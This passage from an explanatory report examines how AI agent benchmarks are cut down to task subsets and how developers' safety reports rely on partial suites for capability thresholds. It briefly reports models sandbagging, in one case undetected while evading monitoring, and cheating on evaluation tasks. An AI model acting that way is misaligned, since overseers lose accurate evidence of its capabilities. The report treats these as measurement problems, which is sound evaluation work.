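information = a² × p²(1 − p)² / (p(1 − p)) = a² × p(1 − p)

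For a given a, this is largest at p = 0.5, where p(1 − p) is 0.25. At 30% or 70%, p(1 − p) is 0.21, or 84% of the maximum. It falls to about half the maximum at 15% or 85%, and to 19% at 5% or 95%. It therefore takes about five tasks with a 5% pass rate to match one with a 50% pass rate.

The formula doesn't quite justify keeping every task that half of past agents solved, because p is the chance that the particular agent being tested solves the task, and the best agents may find such a task easy. Suppose a is 1 and the average agent solves a task half the time. An agent two units of ability above the average will solve it 88% of the time, which makes the task only 42% as informative about that agent as one matched to its ability. Comparing the leading agents therefore requires harder tasks than comparing the whole field.

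How informative a task is also depends on its discrimination, a. A task with a 50% pass rate gives no information about how agents rank if they are all equally likely to pass it, because a is then zero. A task with an a of 2 and a pass rate of 15% is twice as informative as one with an a of 1 and a pass rate of 50%. But a is harder to estimate than a pass rate, and estimating it for every task requires results from many agents. Bowyer and colleagues found that a method based on fitted values of a and b did poorly with the modest numbers of models they used, and agent benchmarks often have only a few dozen results.

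### Testing the 30–70% band

In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Franck Ndzomga tests the simple rule of keeping every task that between 30% and 70% of past agents solved. The data cover eight benchmarks and 33 scaffolds. Seven of the benchmarks come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and have results for 13 to 38 agents each. The eighth, Terminal-Bench 2.0, has 89 command-line tasks and 101 agents, each with five attempts per task.

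Ndzomga held out some agents, chose tasks using only the others, and checked how well those tasks reproduced the held-out agents' results on the full benchmark. Repeating the selection for each held-out group matters because using an agent's results to choose the subset overstates how well the subset ranks that agent. All methods kept the same number of tasks.

The five tests differ in which agents Ndzomga held out. R² measures how well the subset predicts full scores, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average score for every agent. The figures are for the selection method that did best on each benchmark, so they are somewhat inflated.

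| Agents held out | Spearman's rho | R² |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, with others on the same scaffold | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| One agent, with others on any scaffold | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| A random fifth of the agents | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| All the agents on one scaffold | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Each new agent in order of date | 0.90 | 0.71 |

The next table compares the selection methods, with rho averaged over the tests.

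| Benchmark | Tasks kept | 30–70% band | Easiest | Random, average | Random, worst | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 39 of 89 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| GAIA | 82 of 165 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| τ-bench Airline | 28 of 50 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| USACO | 93 of 307 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| Online Mind2Web | 95 of 300 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
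| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 21 of 50 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 15 of 45 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| SciCode | 4 of 65 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.36 | −0.19 | 0.75 |

With SciCode excluded, the band removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, and its rho averaged 0.94 with a low of 0.87. The lowest rho was 0.54 for random selection and 0.56 for greedy selection. With SciCode included, the band's average rho was 0.91.

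Comparing averages is fairer than comparing worst results, because random selection's worst results come from hundreds of draws, whereas the band gives only one subset each time. On four benchmarks, the band beats the average random subset by less than 0.02. Nearly all its advantage comes from τ-bench Airline, Online Mind2Web, CORE-Bench Hard and SciCode.

Choosing the hardest tasks was much worse than any other method (average rho 0.638) because of floor effects. Choosing the easiest worked well, mainly because the easiest tasks on several benchmarks are the ones in the band. The two sets are identical on CORE-Bench Hard, but on USACO they share only 14% of their tasks, and the band does clearly better.

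Sampling evenly across levels of difficulty (stratified selection) did no better than random selection on the seven benchmarks where Ndzomga has results for both methods. Random selection averages 0.885 on those benchmarks and stratified selection 0.877. Ndzomga reports overall averages that favor stratified selection, 0.875 to 0.816, but only the random average includes SciCode, where random selection did very badly.

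### An advantage that is partly arithmetic

Any subset's tasks also count toward the full suite's score, which inflates the subset's agreement with the full suite. The inflation is greater for the 30–70% band than for a random subset, because scores on tasks that nearly every agent passes or fails hardly vary, so the tasks in the middle supply most of the variation in the full score.

Suppose that 20 of 50 tasks have a 50% pass rate, the other 30 have a 10% pass rate, and all the agents are equally good. Scores on the 20 tasks with a 50% pass rate would have a correlation of about 0.81 with scores on all 50, compared with about 0.63 for 20 random tasks. Neither subset could be used to predict which agents would do better on new tasks, because the agents' scores would differ only by chance.

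This probably explains part of the band's advantage. Excluding SciCode, the band beat random selection by the most on Online Mind2Web, τ-bench Airline and CORE-Bench Hard. These are also the benchmarks where the ranking of agents varies most from task to task, so luck and agents' strengths on particular tasks account for more of the variation in scores.

### Why order is easier to predict than scores

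The chosen tasks usually have a different average difficulty from the full suite, so a curator has to convert subset scores into predicted full scores. A simple conversion is

predicted full score = α × subset score + β

The predictions rank the agents correctly as long as α is positive and each agent's own deviation is small, but the predicted scores are correct only if α and β still hold for new agents.

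Suppose α is 0.6 and β is 10, so agents scoring 50 and 60 on the subset are predicted to score 40 and 46 on the full suite. If a new scaffold helps these agents with the hard tasks that the subset omits, their actual scores might be 48 and 54. The predicted order would still be right, but both predictions would be 8 points too low.

On Online Mind2Web, R² fell below zero for agents with an unfamiliar scaffold, while rho stayed above 0.90. Unfamiliarity is a less likely explanation for the lowest R² in the table, 0.54, because a random fifth of the agents shouldn't differ much from the rest. But on most of the benchmarks a fifth is only three to eight agents, and if their scores are similar, even small errors produce a low R².

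*Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains why random subsets sometimes give very inaccurate scores. Language models tend to fail on the same questions, so an unusually easy subset raises all their scores. Testing more models doesn't average this error away, but the error mostly cancels when the models are ranked, as task difficulty does.

A curator who needs full scores should therefore publish predictions with error margins, as Ndzomga advises. He considers a reduced suite unsuitable for claims that depend on an absolute level of ability.

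### When careful selection helps little

*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* used greedy selection to pick 40 of its benchmark's 160 public tasks, five from each of eight areas of teamwork. The subset largely kept the full ranking, with a Kendall's tau of 0.94 on the 25 combinations of model and settings used to choose the tasks.

They then repeated the selection 40 times, choosing tasks using half the combinations and testing on the other half. Tau fell to 0.89, compared with 0.88 for random subsets of the same size. The average score error was 3.3 points, compared with 3.5 for random subsets. Careful selection therefore reduced the score error slightly and made almost no difference to the ranking.

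One likely reason is that few of the tasks were uninformative. Of the 240 tasks, including the private ones, 28 were solved by nearly every model and 8 by almost none, so a random subset contained mostly informative tasks. On CORE-Bench Hard, by contrast, two-thirds of the tasks fall outside the 30–70% band.

The selection method also matters less as subsets grow. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) measures how far apart two models' scores must be for a subset of questions to order them correctly at least 80% of the time. With ten questions, careful selection beat random selection, but no method could reliably order models 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Reliably ordering models with similar scores often took 250 questions, and at that size random selection did about as well as the other methods.

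If the goal is only to find a good agent, dropping weak agents early can save more than dropping tasks. In *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, Srinivasan and Menzies (2026) replayed results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard to estimate the cost of finding an affordable agent whose results were indistinguishable from those of the best affordable one. The target success rate for each method was 80%.

A version of the 30–70% filter that first spends a tenth of the budget estimating pass rates was cheaper than random task selection on four of seven benchmarks, more expensive on two and tied on one. *Successive halving*, which repeatedly drops the lower-scoring half of the agents, was cheapest on six and tied on the seventh. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, it cost $354, compared with $655 for the filter and $756 for random tasks. These figures assume that evaluators know what each attempt will cost. Without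 that knowledge, successive halving was cheapest on four benchmarks.

Srinivasan and Menzies also found that the hardest tasks on SWE-bench Verified Mini cost $4.38 per attempt, compared with $2.59 for tasks in the band. Skipping the hard tasks therefore reduces the cost of a run by a larger percentage than it reduces the number of tasks. But an estimate of the cost of a full run based on the tasks in the band will be about 20% too low.

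### How subsets go out of date

Pass rates rise as models improve. Suppose a new generation of agents has nine times the old agents' odds of solving any task. Tasks that 30% to 70% of the old agents solved now have pass rates of 79% to 95%. Tasks that only 10% of the old agents solved are now the most informative in the suite because their pass rate is 50%, but the subset doesn't include them.

Ndzomga's test on agents in date order covers only about three and a half months on Terminal-Bench. The ranking held up well over that period, but the quality of the selection declined as new agents arrived, and he warns that a large jump in agents' ability could invalidate the subset much faster.

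*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 methods for predicting models' scores on 19 question-answering benchmarks, using 50 questions for each new model. When the new models were similar to the old ones, choosing random questions and fitting a regression to past results reduced the error by 37% compared with a plain average of a random sample. Searching through 10,000 random subsets for the best one increased that reduction only to 42%. When the new models were better than all the old ones, most methods couldn't beat the plain average.

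Ling and colleagues found the same weakness when they chose questions using older models and tested newer ones. The average error was 2.0 points for random subsets and between 2.2 and 24 points for the methods that learned from past results in more complicated ways. Their own method, BestRand, had an error of 1.7 points. It draws 128 random subsets and keeps the one on which five previously tested models score closest to their averages on a larger pool. BestRand seems less likely to overfit because it uses past results only to choose among random subsets.

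Finer scoring can let a subset distinguish new models for longer. For each ALE-Bench contest, Dong and colleagues set a pass mark that half of the models released by the end of 2025 had reached. The ten best models released after that all fell into one tier. With six pass marks per contest, these ten models separated into three tiers, because models could still earn credit for doing better than the older ones.

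### Limits for research benchmarks

Selecting tasks by difficulty band works only if the benchmark has enough tasks of medium difficulty, and new research benchmarks may not. SciCode, which is closer to research than most of the eight benchmarks, had only four tasks in the band. If the band contains fewer than 10% of the tasks, Ndzomga recommends widening it to 25–75%, and then to 15–85%. If that still doesn't give enough tasks, running the full suite is safer.

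Building the subset also takes a lot of compute up front. Ndzomga estimates that five to ten agents must first run the full suite, or about 15 for a stable selection. For MLE-bench, one pass by ten agents would take 18,000 GPU-hours. Even with ten agents, an estimated pass rate of 50% has a standard error of 16 points, so the selection will wrongly include or exclude many tasks near the edges of the band.

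The method has had little testing on benchmarks with continuous scores, such as MLS-Bench. A curator could convert those scores to pass or fail, for example by whether an agent beat the best existing method, but this discards information. A closer equivalent to the original method would be to choose tasks on which scores differ much more between agents than between repeated runs of the same agent.

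The most serious limitation is that the band leaves out the hardest tasks, which makes sense for ranking today's agents but removes the evidence of new abilities. The first agent to solve a research problem that every earlier agent failed would get no credit for it, although this might be the most important result in the evaluation.

### A procedure for choosing a subset

1. Run at least ten to 15 agents on the full suite, with several scaffolds, and set the newest agents aside.
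2. Fix the selection rule in advance and apply it using only the older agents. If the claim is about the leaders, calculate pass rates from the strongest of these agents, and keep every research area that the claim covers.
3. Test the subset on the newest agents. Compare its ranking with the full suite's, with the ranking on the tasks left out, and with several hundred random subsets of the same size. If it does no better than a typical random subset, use a random one stratified by research area.
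4. Keep a few of the hardest tasks as a separate group. Report successes on them individually and leave them out of the ranking score.
5. Publish the task list with a date for reselection. A few months is a reasonable interval while models are improving quickly, since the Terminal-Bench results cover no longer period.
6. Run the full suite on an occasional new agent to check the ranking. Ndzomga suggests choosing new tasks if rho falls below 0.75, but this is lenient. If scores follow a bell curve, a rho of 0.75 means that about 22% of pairs are in the wrong order, compared with 14% at 0.90.
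7. Run the full suite immediately if a new model scores higher on the subset than every agent used to choose it. Its result is outside the range in which anyone has tested the subset, and the tasks that would separate it from the next model are probably among those left out.

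## Task subsets in AI developers' safety reports

AI developers use research benchmarks to help decide whether a new model needs extra safeguards. They publish the results in safety reports and *system cards*, which describe how they tested a model before release. They often run only part of a benchmark, and they change the tests from one model to the next. The choice of tasks can affect both whether they conclude that a model needs extra safeguards and how much it seems to improve on earlier models.

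### Five of RE-Bench's seven tasks

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) checks the model against two thresholds for AI research. A model reaches the automation threshold if it can do all the work of any Google team trying to improve AI capabilities, at about the same cost. It reaches the acceleration threshold if its use has made AI progress much faster than in the past. Google DeepMind also sets a lower *alert threshold*, meant to give warning if a model might reach either of these thresholds before the next assessment.

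The main evidence for both thresholds is RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research tasks that each take people several hours. Google DeepMind ran five of them and left out the two that need internet access, which involve fine-tuning GPT-2 to answer questions and building a scaffold for programming contests in Rust.

Gemini 3 Pro scored roughly twice as high as the Gemini 2.5 models on two tasks, Scaling Law Experiment and Optimize LLM Foundry, and about the same on the other three. Google DeepMind reports that the model "performs better than Gemini 2.5 models" but that its aggregate score is still well below the alert threshold.

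The size of the improvement depends on which tasks are counted. Doubling a score adds an amount equal to the old score, so the gains are s on Scaling Law Experiment and f on Optimize LLM Foundry, where s and f are the old scores. The table is based on a simple average and the assumption that scores on the other three tasks didn't change. The last column uses an invented value of 0.4 for both old scores.

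| Tasks counted | Average gain | If s = f = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| All five | (s + f)/5 | 0.16 |
| Without Scaling Law Experiment | f/4 | 0.10 |
| Without Optimize LLM Foundry | s/4 | 0.10 |
| Without both | 0 | 0 |
| Without one of the other three | (s + f)/4 | 0.20 |
| All seven, if the missing two showed no change | (s + f)/7 | 0.11 |

If either task is dropped, Gemini 3 Pro stays ahead, but the other task then accounts for its whole lead. If both are dropped, it is level with its predecessors. Even the five-task result is weak evidence of better research ability in general, because the average gain is at most 1.6 standard errors for any values of s and f, and statistical significance with five tasks requires about 2.8.

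The scoring rule may also hide progress on the other three tasks. Gemini 3 Pro had 16 two-hour attempts at each task, and its score is an estimate of its best result in 16 attempts. Suppose a model's chance of a strong result in one attempt doubles from 20% to 40%. Its chance of at least one strong result in 16 attempts rises only from 97% to almost 100%. The exception is Scaling Law Experiment, where Google DeepMind uses the average run because the agent can't see its scores and so couldn't pick out its best attempt.

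Needing internet access is a practical reason for leaving out a task, and nothing suggests that Google DeepMind chose the five tasks to make the model look better or worse. But the missing tasks involve fine-tuning and scaffolding, which are common ways to improve AI systems, so they are relevant to the thresholds.

### What a low score can rule out

Google DeepMind doesn't claim that RE-Bench represents all of AI research. It argues almost the opposite: the tasks are a narrow part of what researchers do, so a model that still scores low on them is unlikely to speed up AI progress much. This argument needs four premises:

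1. A model that could do AI researchers' work would score well on these tasks.
2. The tasks are solvable and the grading works.
3. The test drew out the best performance the model is capable of.
4. The score is low by more than the measurement error.

If these hold, a partial suite can be enough to rule out full automation, because a model that lacks any essential skill can't do all of a research team's work. A model that fails on five essential tasks can't make up for it by doing well on two others.

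A finding that a model's average score is below a threshold is less secure when tasks are left out, because high scores on the missing tasks could raise the average. Suppose the threshold is an average of 1 over seven tasks, and a model averages 0.4 on five of them. It would need to average (7 × 1 − 5 × 0.4)/2 = 2.5 on the other two to reach the threshold. If it averaged 0.9 on the five, it would need only 1.25 on the other two. Leaving out tasks is therefore least likely to change the conclusion when the score is far below the threshold, as Google DeepMind reports for Gemini 3 Pro. Its written results don't give the aggregate score or the threshold as a number, so readers can't check the margin this way.

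Counting the best of 16 attempts also strengthens the argument, because a model that still scores low probably can't do the tasks well. However, it makes small improvements between models harder to see.

The first premise is more convincing for automation than for acceleration. A model could speed up research by being excellent at one common job, even if it were poor at everything else. If researchers spend half their time on a job that a model does ten times as fast, their work takes 55% as long as before. A low average on five tasks wouldn't rule out such a speedup, especially if none of the five involves that job. Google DeepMind expects automation and acceleration to arrive together, but it accepts that either could increase some risks by itself.

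OpenAI-Proof Q&A (OPQA) had 20 problems from OpenAI's own research and engineering, each of which had delayed a major project by at least a day. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2, from December 2025, reported that the highest score so far was 8%. OpenAI used this test and three others to rule out that GPT-5.2 had reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, which is the level of a capable mid-career research engineer. By July 2026, OpenAI had found that some of the problems were impossible under the test conditions, but it didn't say how many. A score of 8% would mean that the model solved 11% of the remaining problems if five were impossible, and 32% if 15 were.

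As for the third premise, Google DeepMind used the scaffold from the original RE-Bench study with few changes. A better scaffold might have raised the scores considerably, as AIDE did for GPT-4o on MLE-bench. A model might also underperform on purpose (*sandbagging*). When Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave GPT-5.6 Sol an incentive to answer incorrectly, the model's accuracy didn't drop. But the premise is becoming harder to verify. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the newer model could sandbag without detection when testers pushed it to evade monitoring.

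### Why a high score proves less

A model needs to do well on these tasks to automate AI research, but a model that does well on them could still lack other skills that researchers need.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model has a 20% chance of being able to automate AI research. A capable model would score low only 5% of the time, and an incapable one 60% of the time. The chance that the model is capable then becomes

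after a low score: (0.20 × 0.05) / (0.20 × 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.60) = 2%

after a high score: (0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.40) = 37%

The low score makes it almost certain that the model is incapable, but even with the high score, the model is more likely to be incapable than capable. With narrower tasks, more incapable models would score high. If 80% of them did, a high score would raise the chance that the model is capable to only 23%.

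Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro's cybersecurity skills on 12 hard challenges that each involve a single step, such as writing code to exploit a known weakness. It solved 11, up from six for the Gemini 2.5 models, and passed the alert threshold. On 13 newer challenges that simulate complete attacks, it solved none from start to finish, and Google DeepMind concluded that it hadn't reached the main threshold.

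High scores on general benchmarks don't guarantee good work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for its employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

Cheating can also raise a score. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated unusually often on its software tasks, and didn't consider the result a robust measure of the model's abilities. According to OpenAI, METR judged from other test results and incident reports that the model would not enable fully automated AI research.

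Developers can act on a high score without treating it as proof. Google DeepMind continues to apply cybersecurity safeguards to Gemini 3 Pro because the model passed the alert threshold, though not the main one. This is reasonable if unnecessary safeguards do much less harm than missing a dangerous capability.

### OpenAI's 30 contests and ten papers

For GPT-5, OpenAI ran 30 of the 75 MLE-bench contests. In the GPT-5.2 card, OpenAI describes its 30 as the "most interesting and diverse" of the contests under 50 gigabytes and ten hours. It doesn't explain what the ten hours measure, but they are probably running time. They can't be human working time as estimated by Chan and colleagues, because those estimates exceed ten hours for five of the 30 contests.

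OpenAI's selection rule doesn't determine the list of contests. Another team could apply the size limit, which excludes the large melanoma contest in MLE-bench Lite, for example, but couldn't work out which contests OpenAI would find most interesting and diverse.

OpenAI used only ten of PaperBench's 20 papers, each with less than 10 gigabytes of external data. On CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, it ran 34 of 40 tasks because it had trouble moving the rest to its own computers. Both filters are practical, but they favour research on small datasets and tasks that suit OpenAI's systems.

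GPT-5.2 scored about the same as an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, on the 30 contests and one percentage point lower on the ten papers. OpenAI describes the two models as similar in self-improvement capability. The results are consistent with that description but don't show that the models are equal. By the formula for two agents, the smallest gap that 30 contests can reliably detect is about 13 to 26 points, so OpenAI could easily have missed a real difference of ten points.

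Results for each task would help readers judge such comparisons. The same card gives them for a cybersecurity test with nine scenarios, each a simulated network. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed seven and GPT-5.2 passed six, so the 11-point difference comes from one scenario. According to a footnote, OpenAI had fixed two of the scenarios since the earlier model's release. For MLE-bench and PaperBench, the card gives only overall results, so readers can't check how the scores would change if one task were left out.

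### New tests in 2026

In its July 2026 card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI introduced a new set of AI self-improvement tests.

| Test | What the agent does | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Finds bugs in OpenAI's own past experiments | 41 bugs |
| KernelGen 1P | Writes fast low-level code for OpenAI's hardware | Not stated |
| NanoGPT | Speeds up the training of a small language model | 1 training problem |
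| PostTrainBench Lite | Improves an existing model in five hours | 12 combinations |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Enters Kaggle-style contests | 72 contests |

OpenAI wanted its new set to have more realistic tasks that cover a whole piece of work. It also says that models were close to the maximum score on one older test, Monorepo-Bench, and that another, OPQA, contained impossible problems. The new set leaves out PaperBench, and the system card doesn't explain why.

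MLE-Bench Revised keeps the contests that OpenAI considered most informative from the earlier 30-contest test and replaces others with contests from 2025 and 2026. Agents can now check their test score up to three times before finishing. Their final score is a percentile among strong solutions that OpenAI generated with extra compute, instead of a medal. A score of 60 on the new version therefore can't be compared with a 60% medal rate on the old one.

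PostTrainBench Lite has 12 combinations of three base models and four target benchmarks, so an agent that is especially good at one benchmark benefits three times. If base models, benchmarks and particular pairings each account for a third of the variation in the gap between two agents, the 12 combinations are equivalent to 3/(1/3 + 1/4 + 1/12) = 4.5 independent tasks. The Lite version also halves the full version's ten-hour limit, which could change how agents rank.

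The sizes of the tests matter when their scores are combined into a single number. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol beat GPT-5.5 by 16 points on OpenAI's self-improvement suite. If this is an equally weighted average of the five tests, NanoGPT's single problem would count as much as all 72 contests combined. Sol could also have gained 16 points on each test, or 40 points on two and nothing on the other three, much like Gemini 3 Pro on RE-Bench.

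OpenAI kept the same five tests for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Astra scored 78.05% in debugging (32 of the 41 bugs), an improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports that this is below its indicative threshold for High capability, but doesn't give the threshold in the text. With so few bugs, the choice of bugs gives the score a standard error of up to 6.5 points. If the threshold were 85%, for example, Astra would have crossed it by solving three more bugs.

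Two and a half months later, OpenAI decided that GPT-6.2 Astra did meet the High threshold for self-improvement. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that it is the first model at that level that the company has released to the public. GPT-6.2 Sol, released with it, did not meet the threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists the tests it used to assess High capability separately from "additional informational assessments". This makes it clearer which tasks the decision depends on. The list would be more useful still if developers fixed it before seeing the results, because they could otherwise move a test with an inconvenient result into the informational group.

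In July 2026, Google DeepMind's safety page still listed only the Gemini 3 Pro report, so it offered no later RE-Bench result for comparison.

### How much carries over from one report to the next

Dong and colleagues examined 57 system cards, published between 2024 and 2026, for the flagship models of seven developers. They found that only about a third of a card's results on agent benchmarks were comparable with those for the same developer's previous flagship. They counted results as comparable if the benchmark, version, subset and harness (the software that runs the test) were all the same. Switching from all of PaperBench to ten papers would fail this standard, as would switching from MLE-bench to MLE-Bench Revised.

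Saturation is a common reason for dropping a test. The last card for a flagship model to report SWE-bench Verified appeared in April 2026, when the top ten agents solved between 76% and 80% of the benchmark's tasks. In its card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI retired two cybersecurity tests because models had saturated them. On a test of online influence campaigns, a version of Claude Mythos 5.1 trained only to be helpful scored in the range for one risk threshold, but Anthropic notes that the test appears saturated.

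Replacing a saturated test with a harder one usually lowers scores, which lets the developer argue again that the model lacks a capability. That argument holds only if a model capable of serious harm would pass the harder tasks, and this needs checking each time. Google DeepMind's newer cybersecurity challenges are a reasonable replacement because they test complete attacks, which are closer to the danger the company wants to rule out. Unusually difficult puzzles would be a worse choice, even if the model failed all of them.

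Developers also change their task sets because of contamination, which occurs when a model has already seen the answers or related material. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which uses publicly known weaknesses in web browser software, and OpenAI suspects that familiarity inflated the result. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the weakness it was given, remembered a different one and exploited that instead. OpenAI therefore built another version from weaknesses that became public after the model's knowledge cutoff.

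Cost probably explains some of the subsets, such as the limits on data and running time. Developers also change how they score tests they continue to use. Between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI slightly changed how it runs and scores ExploitBench, which raised scores a little. It also replaced the grader for another cybersecurity test after finding that the public grader made mistakes. Better grading is useful, but readers who compare scores from the two models' system cards could mistake a change in grading for progress.

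Running the old models on the new tests avoids most of these problems. OpenAI did this when it introduced the new self-improvement tests, reporting results for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 as well as GPT-5.6. Readers can then compare the models on the same tasks, but they can't tell whether the new tests would have led to the same safety decisions about the older models. OpenAI also warns that the older models' scores may come from later versions than the ones it first released.

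Developers could make the change easier to follow by running a few models on both the old and new tests before retiring the old tests. Dong and colleagues needed only three reference agents to link the two halves of ALE-Bench. Publishing results for each task would also help, because readers could then redo the comparison using only the tasks the two reports share.
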